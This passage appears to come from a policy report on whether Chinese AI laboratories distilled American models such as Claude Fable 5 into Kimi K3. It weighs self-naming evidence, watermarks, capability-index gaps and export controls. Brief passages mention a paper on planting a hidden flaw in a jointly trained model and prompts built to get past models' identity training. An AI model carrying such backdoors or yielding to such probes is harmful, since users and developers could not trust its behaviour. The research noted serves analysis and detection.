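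Reuters' third example is a February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. *AgentConductor* (2026), which fits Reuters' description, starts from 450 competition programming problems. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a plan for dividing the work among several AI agents. The researchers then described different kinds of failure to GPT-4o and had it write improved plans. Adding easier problems brought the total to 4,500 examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o's plans served as a starting point, much as Lambert argues distillation usually does.

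These papers show that Chinese companies and universities trained models on the answers of American ones, and roughly how they did it. They are a poor guide to how much a leading laboratory gains, because the models trained this way are mostly small, the American models they learned from are often a generation old when the paper appears, and the companies with the most to hide have little reason to publish. The count of 300 documents also doesn't show how common the practice is, since there is no total to compare it with. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations replied that it is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The papers are compatible with both views.

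### Why some laboratories copy more

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, including the three that Anthropic had accused in February. He came back convinced that they distil mainly because they lack good data. American developers can pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have engineers and consultants write and grade training examples. China has no comparable industry. One team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor and unreliable.

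Xu divides the laboratories into independents, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun, and those inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed and Xiaomi's MiMo. Xu expected the second group to need distillation much less because it can draw on data from the parent companies' other businesses, and pointed out that Anthropic had not caught any laboratory in that group distilling.

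Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen, and in September it also accused Xiaomi. So a rich parent company is a worse predictor than Xu thought. The explanation may still hold for particular skills. Alibaba has plenty of data about shoppers, but that data does little to teach a model to complete a long programming job. Alibaba's 2025 paper also fits this explanation, since the researchers used their own model for Chinese, where it was strong, and OpenAI's models for everything else.

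Xu expects that ending distillation would set some laboratories back only temporarily, because a data industry is far easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) finds that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models, so Chinese developers may also have a source other than distillation.

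### What Chinese policy asks for

The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for training, fine-tuning and distilling models. A factory that wants a small model for checking parts can distil it from Alibaba's Qwen. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case at Alibaba, where a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to complete database queries almost as well as one with 7 billion, and ran 1.4 times as fast.

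This emphasis matches congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who thinks Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not aiming for AGI. They do support the accused companies. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses.

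American officials raised the copying campaigns with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. All this looks more like the Chinese government tolerating the copying than directing it, and the NSA, CISA and FBI allege only that the government was likely aware of it.

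### From company to state

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, sorts the accused companies by their ties to the Chinese state. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online companion to SCSP's October 2026 report, lists documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. Most of the documented government uses date from 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek released R1.

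Evidence of military use comes largely from purchasing notices and patents. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from bodies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, indicated the use of DeepSeek models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, supplied tenders for the investigation, and Reuters could not verify all of them. A tender shows what an office wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA was using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu for intelligence work. It found patent applications for systems that write intelligence reports and process satellite images.

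Recorded Future also thinks that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI. Meta has released models that anyone can download, so the PLA can get some of its AI capability without distillation or a Chinese company. Estimates of the harm from copying should treat that capability as something the PLA would have anyway.

None of these records documents a single skill's path along the whole route described in section 1, from an American model's answers to use by a state body. SCSP writes that its diagram of the route is "not a traced chain for every model". Just Security bases its case for government action on the need to prevent such transfers under military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military institutions. The policy is a reason to expect transfers but doesn't show that any have occurred.

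Zhipu, which the three US agencies list as Z.AI, may have closer military ties than SCSP's four companies. The House committees devote an annex of their report to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. But even if military hackers used Zhipu's model every day, an investigator would still have to work out how much of the model's ability came from American models' answers and how much from Zhipu's own engineers.

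The two cases closest to a complete link do not involve the company. Both come from *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), which reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation. In one, members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force trained small models on GPT-3.5's summaries of computer code, and found no significant difference in quality between the small models and GPT-3.5. In the other, researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media. In both cases, the model distilled, the skill and the intended user are on record. But the skills are modest, as many free models could summarise code by 2025, and neither case includes a deployed system.

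Some of Cheung's other evidence is weaker. To show that Chinese researchers conceal copying, Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China about planting a hidden flaw in a model that many participants train together. Distillation helps hide the tampering, but the paper has no obvious connection to copying Claude or GPT. Three of Cheung's notes, including the one for the Claude classifier, also appear to have swapped places, which makes the cases harder to check. Cheung's summary calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI, but the conclusion says its role is "not decisive", which fits the evidence better.

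### Models that call themselves Claude

The models themselves may contain evidence of copying. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes referred to itself as Claude. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, treat this as a sign that Moonshot trained it on Anthropic's data. Cheung describes a similar finding by a team that included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. When the team used prompts designed to get past the models' training about their own identity, Qwen-Max introduced itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

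A laboratory that trains on Claude's replies and forgets to delete the ones containing Claude's name could easily produce such a model. But people also post conversations with Claude on the open web, and a model trained on enough of them may behave the same way. The name could also come through a third party. Wang's experiment in section 4 used published coding sessions with Fable 5, which any laboratory could have downloaded. According to Ji and Pedone, the American company Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling model partly on Kimi K2.5's outputs, so Inkling could have acquired one of Claude's habits without its makers using Claude.

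A little probability shows why self-naming is weak evidence. If D means that the laboratory trained directly on Claude's replies, and W means that the model only saw Claude's text on the open web, then

odds of D over W after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | D) / P(evidence | W).

If, to use invented numbers, 40% of models in the first group and 20% in the second sometimes called themselves Claude, then a model's use of the name would only double the odds that it belongs to the first group. The absence of the name is also weak evidence, since a careful copier searches the training data for "Claude" and deletes what it finds.

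A better test would use text that never appeared on the web. Anthropic could hide linked phrases in its replies to suspected accounts and later test the suspect model for them, using the method of Ma and colleagues from section 5. That method has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 2%, so a positive result would multiply the odds that the model was trained on those replies by about 50. The investigator should run the downloaded weights, because a transfer station may secretly substitute another model and some coding software adds a prompt identifying the model as Claude. A positive result would still not show whether the laboratory had queried Claude itself or bought the logs.

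A model's habits are harder to remove from training data than its name. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares how models use tools and phrase their replies. Of all the models from other companies, Kimi-K2 most resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on one measure the two were more alike than some pairs of Anthropic's own models. Both often opened with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!". When a customer wanted to exchange a purchase, both first looked the customer up by email, which the task didn't require, while GPT-5 skipped that step and used the name and postcode. A shared habit that serves no purpose is stronger evidence that one model learned from another than a shared skill is, because two good models may develop the same skill independently.

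In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers showed texts to three recent models and asked which AI had written them. All three attributed almost every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This is consistent with the three US agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, and with Anthropic's report of a Moonshot campaign between May and July 2026. The open web alone is a hard way to explain the result, because other recent models were trained on much the same web, yet the three models mostly attributed texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT.

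The results only partly match the reported campaigns. Anthropic says Alibaba used its exchanges to distil Claude into Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the three judges at this task, correctly attributed most texts by the three releases before Qwen3.8 to Alibaba. It also attributed most texts by Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot, although that model had called itself Claude. The judges' training data may include text from older Chinese models, and the judges may attribute a new model's text to the most similar family in that data. If so, K3's style really is close to Claude's, but the contrast between K3 and K2.5 partly reflects what was in the judges' training data. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with judges trained on plenty of K3's text.

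China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt the accusations. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Five weeks is too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but a laboratory could add fine-tuning data to a nearly finished model in that time. MiniMax had turned to a new Claude model within a day of that model's launch.

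### The claim of watermarks

On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the administration was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models, MeriTalk reports. He named no companies and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft*.

Cheung takes the Chinese models' statements about their identity as corroborating Bessent, but the output "I am Claude" is not a watermark in the technical sense of section 5. Bessent may have meant slips of this kind, or similarities in style. If so, all the rival explanations for them also apply to his claim.

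If Bessent meant real watermarks, they probably weren't Anthropic's. Chang and colleagues date the watermark in new Claude models to August 2026, after the interview and after K3's release. Google researchers published a method for watermarking text in 2024, so the watermarks could have been another company's. That company could support the claim by running a test like Chang and colleagues' on open-weight Chinese models and publishing the results. For Claude, such a test can only work on models that learned from text written after the watermarking began, so it cannot show whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5.

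## How soon rivals matched models that were released, shown or withheld

If access to a model is what lets rivals catch up, they should match it sooner when anyone can buy it than when its developer only describes it or keeps it private. Scores and release dates allow a rough check of this for several models since 2020.

### The gap in points and in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, Epoch AI estimates one number for each model, its capability *C*, and two for each benchmark. These are the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the standard form of such a model,

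score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

SCSP read the gap between the best American and Chinese models off Epoch's chart for several dates. It added a later comparison between Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 163, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 158. The last column converts the gap from points to time at 14 points a year, which is about how fast scaling01 found both OpenAI and Moonshot were improving.

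| Date | Gap in ECI points | Gap at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | 22 months |
| January 2025 | 3 | 2.6 months |
| November 2025 | 9 | 7.7 months |
| Summer 2026 | 5 | 4.3 months |

The conversion is crude. It gives a lag of 22 months for September 2023, when GPT-4, the leading American model, had been out for only six months. Epoch AI measures the lag directly. For each day, it finds the best Chinese model and counts the time since the leading American model was last at that level. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

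Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's latest figures show that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months, so the leading models must have been improving faster than that. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved by 25 points a year. At that rate, the summer's 5-point gap would equal less than two and a half months.

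scaling01 compared K3 with the American models that scored just above and just below it, and estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The estimate used preliminary scores of 155.5 for K3 and 160 for Fable 5. Both scores are lower than SCSP's figures, but the gap between them is nearly the same. That gap is uncertain because the models' ranges, about 154 to 158 for K3 and 158 to 165 for Fable 5, almost touch.

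The lag differs on other tests. On an index by Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 found K3 only about a month and a half behind. Results like this were behind headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In cybersecurity, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models older than K3 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. That lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and it remains longer for attacks that take many steps. Moonshot AI itself wrote in *Kimi K3* that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

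### Other reasons the gap could close

SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation", because benchmark scores do not show how much of Chinese laboratories' progress was their own and how much came from distillation. Several other things changed at the same time.

One is computing power. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Nathan Lambert says that Chinese laboratories have gained much more of it since training their previous models, through smuggling and through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Florian Brand adds that Chinese-made chips are taking over some of the work. Chinese companies also have far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use more of their chips for training. They have also begun to buy more training data from outside suppliers.

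K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, the previous largest open-weight model. According to Lambert, a Moonshot engineer said it helps that the company is trying to catch up rather than push the frontier, because the leaders have already found out which directions work. scaling01 adds that American companies were holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026, so comparing released products understated the gap between laboratories.

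The gap tripled between January and November 2025, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were both copying American models, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. If distillation were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed during that period. OpenAI put GPT-5 on sale in August 2025 with a score of 150, but by the end of the year no Chinese model had passed even o3, which had gone on sale in April with a score of 147. The gap might have grown more without copying, or copied answers might take more than a few months to improve a finished model. The scores don't rule out either possibility, but they count against the idea that buying access to a better model quickly produces an equal one.

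scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale copying by looking for a sudden acceleration in Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't regard this as good evidence, because the index rewards public, easily practised skills, and because the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories.

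### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public for three days from June 9, 2026, withdrew it while temporary US export controls applied to it, and reopened access on July 1. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 37 days after Fable 5 first went on sale. Rivals had been able to buy Fable 5's answers for about 18 of those days.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports that he also described an internal platform for switching between access routes to avoid detection. He published no evidence. The three agencies repeated the claim in September. CyberScoop reports that they listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that they said Moonshot had distilled for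 K2 and K3.

Moonshot did not comment officially, but a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". Moonshot employee Randy Xian ridiculed the accusation on X, writing sarcastically that Fable 5 went public on July 1, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the American company Snorkel AI, seriously argued that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Lambert also thinks the timing means Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3, though it could help later models.

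Xian and Hancock both leave out the three days in June. They also respond to a stronger claim than Kratsios made, because a company can use Fable 5's answers to help develop a model without training the whole model on them. The better question is how much Moonshot could have collected and used in five weeks.

Three days are enough to collect a useful amount of text. Alibaba's operators averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day with Claude in the spring. At that rate, three days would yield 1.9 million exchanges, or 19 to 48 billion tokens on Lambert's earlier assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. Even if 96% of the collected text were repetition, 0.8 to 1.9 billion tokens would remain. Nobody has published how much Moonshot took from Fable 5. But Anthropic has reported a Moonshot campaign that ran from May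 to July, so Moonshot probably had accounts ready when Fable 5 appeared.

It is harder to see how Moonshot could have used the answers in time. The company must have completed most of K3's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, before June 9. Fine-tuning on another model's answers comes next, and most of the later training builds on it. To make full use of Fable 5, Moonshot would have had to go back to fine-tuning in June and repeat much of the work that followed. So the objection about timing still has force even with the corrected dates.

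A smaller, late addition is more plausible. Lambert says Chinese companies have usually released a model within hours or days of finishing its reinforcement learning, or at most about a week, so Moonshot may still have been training K3 in early July. He also notes that laboratories increasingly rely on multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student model attempts a task itself and several teacher models, often specialised versions of the company's own model, guide its corrections. A laboratory could train one specialist on Fable 5's answers in a few weeks and use it to teach a model that was otherwise nearly finished. It is not known whether Moonshot did this.

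Moonshot could also have had Fable 5 grade K3's attempts during reinforcement learning, though probably not all of them. Lambert recalls that another company's final training run involved 20 to 40 million attempts. Grading that many over 18 days would take 1.1 to 2.2 million requests a day, about 1.7 to 3.5 times Alibaba's average in the spring. Lambert argues that the cost would be prohibitive, but this part of his argument is weaker. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) gives an official price of $50 per million output tokens, so replies of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1 million to $2 million. Having Fable 5 read the attempts would add to that, but Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May, and transfer stations sell access at a discount. There are better reasons to doubt that Moonshot did this: Fable 5 is slow, and such grading is unreliable.

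If Moonshot had gained access to Fable 5 earlier, the timing would not be a problem. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to a closely related model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April, and criminals do steal credentials from legitimate customers. However, the reported accusations against Moonshot don't include early access.

The two sides are easiest to reconcile if K3 owes a good deal to a year of copying from GPT and older Claude models, and a little to Fable 5. The White House would then be right that Moonshot used Fable 5, and Lambert would be nearly right that it made no difference. The agencies say Moonshot had been extracting millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, The Next Web reports. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi gives Fable 5 more weight and thinks much of the copying was probably from it. But he calls distillation "nothing close to the whole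 story" and attributes many of K3's gains to its size.

K3's general ability doesn't require a special explanation, because a lag of four to five months, though short, is within the range that Epoch measured before Fable 5 existed. Brand, who used K3 for his own programming, judged it about as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which roughly agrees with scaling01's estimate. Its strengths are uneven. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests, and it led every other model in a public contest to build web pages. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Either copying or reinforcement learning would produce this pattern if it were aimed at coding and agent tasks.

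Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on Arena's coding leaderboard, and a model that only imitates others is unlikely to surpass all of them. Lambert and Brand point out that if fine-tuning on another model's answers were enough, other companies could easily catch up with K3 by training on its answers. Both arguments show that Moonshot did much more than copy. Copying may still have saved it some months, and Lambert thinks a few months is a realistic gain in a particular field.

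If Anthropic had not released Fable 5, Moonshot would probably still have launched a model with about the same general ability as K3 in July. Moonshot most likely gained some skill at coding and agent work from Fable 5, and perhaps part of the writing style that leads other models to misidentify K3's text as Claude's. It gained little know-how about design or training, because it built K3 on two designs of its own, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and Claude's answers do not reveal how Anthropic trained Claude. Developers whose models came out later in the year may have gained more from the release, because they had months to use Fable 5's answers.

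### o1, R1 and o3

OpenAI gave rivals less to copy when it released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Customers received the model's answers and a summary of its reasoning, but not the full reasoning trace. OpenAI did announce that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, and that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, on January 20, 2025. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while the best American model at the time scored about 142.

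OpenAI's announcement gave rivals awareness and a small but valuable piece of know-how. A laboratory unsure whether to put its computing power into larger models or into reinforcement learning now knew that reinforcement learning worked, but not how to choose the problems, reward the answers or keep the training stable.

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without example traces, is the best evidence that the company could work out how to train reasoning by itself. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on AIME problems from 15.6% to 71.0%. o1's hidden traces were therefore probably unnecessary, even if DeepSeek obtained some deceptively through OpenAI's API, as OpenAI alleged. But DeepSeek built R1-Zero on V3, which the US agencies say had learned from American models. DeepSeek may therefore have copied ordinary skills from GPT-4o but found its own way to train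 reasoning.

DeepSeek then published R1's weights and the method it had worked out for itself, within about four months of OpenAI's preview. OpenAI may have slowed direct imitation by hiding the traces, but it did not keep the general method secret for long.

Rivals took longer to pass OpenAI's next reasoning model, although OpenAI showed and released it in much the same way. OpenAI showed o3 and some of its test results in December 2024 and released it to customers on April 16, 2025. In July, seven months after OpenAI showed o3 and three months after it released the model, Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.3, within 1.5 points of o3. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so Alibaba may have matched o3. But the best Chinese scores hardly changed for the rest of the year.

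A likely reason is that the first steps in reinforcement learning took relatively little computing power. A laboratory that knew the method worked could apply it to a model it already had. Later gains required more computing power and a large supply of difficult practice problems, which a laboratory cannot get from a demonstration or a set of answers.

The January 2025 gap of 3 points also depends on which models one counts. OpenAI had already shown o3, which eventually scored about 7 points above R1. That probably overstates the gap in January, because the version OpenAI sold in April may have been better than the one it showed in December. Still, a government that judged the American lead only by the models on sale in January would have underestimated it.

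### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and published a system card, but did not sell the model to the public. It gave access to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps makers of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws in their software. A rival could read about the model's abilities, but could collect answers to train on only by getting in through one of those organisations.

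Anthropic's published material still revealed a good deal. scaling01 learned from the system card that Anthropic's employees had been using the model since February 24, so the company's internal lead was at least six weeks longer than the announcement date suggested. Anthropic had also scored the model on its own version of the ECI, and outsiders converted that score to about 161 on Epoch's scale, with a likely range of 158 to 166.

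A rival can make a cruder estimate from a single published result. Rearranging the formula for the ECI gives

*C* = *D* + ln[score / (1 − score)] / *a*.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a developer reports a score of 75%. Then *C* is 150 + ln 3 / 0.1, or about 161. For real benchmarks, Epoch estimates the difficulty and slope from models that anyone can test. A single percentage in a system card is then enough to place a hidden model on the scale, though with a large margin of error.

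In July, three months after the announcement, K3 was still several points below Mythos Preview. scaling01 extended past trends to predict when Chinese models would reach 161. The trend for the best Chinese models gave March 7, 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's steeper trend gave December 23, 2026, eight to nine months after the announcement. Gordon reports that analysts had also not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

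It is misleading to treat the gap between scaling01's forecasts of eight to eleven months and the four months between o1-preview and R1 as evidence for withholding. The forecasts estimate how long rivals will take to reach the current American level, while a lag such as K3's measures how long ago American models were at the rival's current level. Measured at the same time and on the same scale, the lag was about five months and the forecast was eight to eleven. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large step above earlier models, so it would have been hard to match even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone.

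The period of withholding was also short. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. It scored 160, so rivals could then buy answers from a model with nearly the same general ability as the withheld one. If a Chinese company reaches 161 in early 2027, no one will be able to tell how much of the delay those nine weeks caused. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because Fable's safeguards kept the most sensitive skills from the public for longer.

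Until June, then, rivals gained almost nothing from Mythos Preview except the knowledge that a model could reach this level and find software flaws well enough for Anthropic to restrict it. It is unclear whether this changed what they worked on. scaling01 notes that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3 concerns cybersecurity. Moonshot may not have made cybersecurity a priority, or may have preferred not to advertise the results.

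### GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 disclosed much more than developers now do. It gave the number of parameters, the architecture, the mixture of training data and the results on dozens of tests. OpenAI withheld the weights and at first let only selected users try the API. Rivals made little use of distillation, because few people yet trained large models on other models' answers.

Most organisations nevertheless took a long time to match GPT-3. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a larger model, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't reveal it for another year. Huawei announced a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, although a model of that size wasn't necessarily as capable as GPT-3. Outside researchers couldn't get the weights of a model built to match GPT-3 until Meta offered them in May 2022.

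The obstacles identified in Ben Cottier's study (see section 1) explain why a detailed paper did not lead to quick copies. Organisations without the computing power or the expertise could make little use of the know-how in the paper. DeepMind and Google had both, so they gained mainly awareness. The paper also saved them some experiments, but they could probably have done those themselves.

The skill did not leak in this case. Every organisation that built an equivalent had to train it from general text and pay for the computing power. Today, a company in the same position could improve a weaker model by training it on answers from the API, though the experiments in section 4 suggest the model would gain more in narrow skills than in general ability.

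### Exposure and speed

| Model | What rivals had | Closest response | Time taken | Rivals' main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Detailed paper, then limited access | Gopher; Meta's model for researchers | 7 months; 24 months | Awareness for strong laboratories, know-how for others |
| o1 | Answers, summaries, test results | R1 | 4 months | Awareness and the general method |
| o3 | Test results, then answers | A Qwen model within 1.5 points | 7 months after it was shown, 3 after it went on sale | Probably some skill |
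| Mythos Preview | Test results; answers for vetted users only | None by July 2026 | 8 to 11 months, as a forecast | Awareness |
| Fable 5 | Answers for 18 days, test results | K3, about 5 points behind | 5 weeks, but most of the work came earlier | Perhaps some skill in coding |

How much a developer revealed doesn't predict how fast rivals responded. OpenAI published the most know-how about GPT-3, but most organisations took far longer to match it than DeepSeek took to match o1. The rivals' abilities seem to matter more. By late 2024, DeepSeek had a strong model, an experienced team and enough chips to try reinforcement learning as soon as it knew the method worked. Few organisations were as well prepared when GPT-3 came out in 2020.

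Five models are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. People study o1 and Fable 5 because a Chinese company soon released something similar. Products that rivals took years to match, or never tried to match, attract less attention. The models also differ in how much they improved on earlier ones, as Mythos Preview shows. Dates alone can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of secrecy.

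### What published evaluations add

When a model is on general sale, rivals learn little from the developer's own test results that they couldn't find out themselves. Anyone with an account can run the same benchmarks, and groups such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish comparable scores within days. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 without a system card, Moonshot would still have known by the end of June roughly how good it was.

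When a developer withholds a model, its published results are almost the only source rivals have. This was true of o3 between December 2024 and April 2025. It was also true of Mythos Preview, which scaling01 could not have placed on Epoch's scale without Anthropic's publications. A developer that withholds a model but publishes its scores stops most of the leakage of skill, but still releases the capability information that rivals can use fastest. Publishing the scores also warns governments and companies that need to prepare, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

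A rival laboratory can also see which benchmark scores customers compare and train its models for those tests. scaling01 suggests that Chinese laboratories have closed the gap fastest on the Artificial Analysis index partly because its tasks are public and suit reinforcement learning. This would help to explain why K3 was about a month and a half behind on that index but about five months behind on the ECI. However, rivals get this information more from the test being public than from any one developer's results on it.

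Developers can publish a system card but reveal less in it. They can report that a model has crossed a danger threshold and withhold the exact score, or describe a failure without the task that produced it. Such changes make it harder for outsiders to check the company's safety claims, and they hide little from rivals if the developer plans to sell the model a few weeks later.

The United States also learns about China from releases. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly evaluated K3 before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. If Moonshot had kept the model to itself, both governments would have had to rely on intelligence or on Moonshot's own account of what the model could do.

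## What export controls and restricted releases have achieved

A government can try to slow a rival's AI companies by restricting their access to the chips they train on or the models they copy. The United States has done both, and American developers have added their own restrictions. Each restriction is a rough test of how much less rivals and developers learn when access narrows.

### Buying answers instead of chips

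Chip controls make copying more attractive, because a laboratory short of chips can buy answers from a better model instead. But the laboratory still needs chips to build a model good enough to learn from those answers, train that model on them, and run the reinforcement learning that follows.

These stages need very different amounts of computing power. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. Suppose *N* is 50 billion and the laboratory has 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a realistic 40% of their top speed, the chips together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of copied answers takes 3 × 10²² operations, or a little over a day. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of general text takes 9 × 10²⁴, or nearly a year. So chip limits can make it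 hard to build the student model, but they can hardly stop a laboratory that already has one from training it on copied answers.

Chip controls and measures against copying also strengthen each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory needs 100 units of computing power to build its next model alone, or 80 if it can copy some of the training data. With 10 units a month, the model takes eight months with copying and ten without. If chip controls cut the supply to 5 units a month, it takes 16 months with copying and 20 without. Blocking copying therefore adds two months when chips are plentiful and four when they are scarce. Together, the two measures add 12 months, two more than the sum of their separate effects.

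### Chip controls before November 2026

The US government has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though not steadily. A November 2023 rule required a licence to sell such chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this created an opening for Chinese companies' operations abroad, which the Commerce Department took a year to close. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that, in the department's view, the 2023 requirement had stayed in force throughout. It is unclear how many chips were shipped in the meantime. The department's May 2026 guidance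 let data centres keep using them.

In the same period the government made other chips easier for China to buy. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now decides case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China, instead of presuming it will refuse. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a 25% tariff, a 50% cap on volume and third-party testing. Any estimate of how "the chip controls" affected Chinese AI in 2026 therefore combines several policies with opposing effects.

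Enforcement is also difficult because a Chinese company can use chips that never enter China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Customs checks for smuggled hardware would not detect this arrangement, since Alibaba needed only a network connection.

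### The rule on remote computing

The Commerce Department restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

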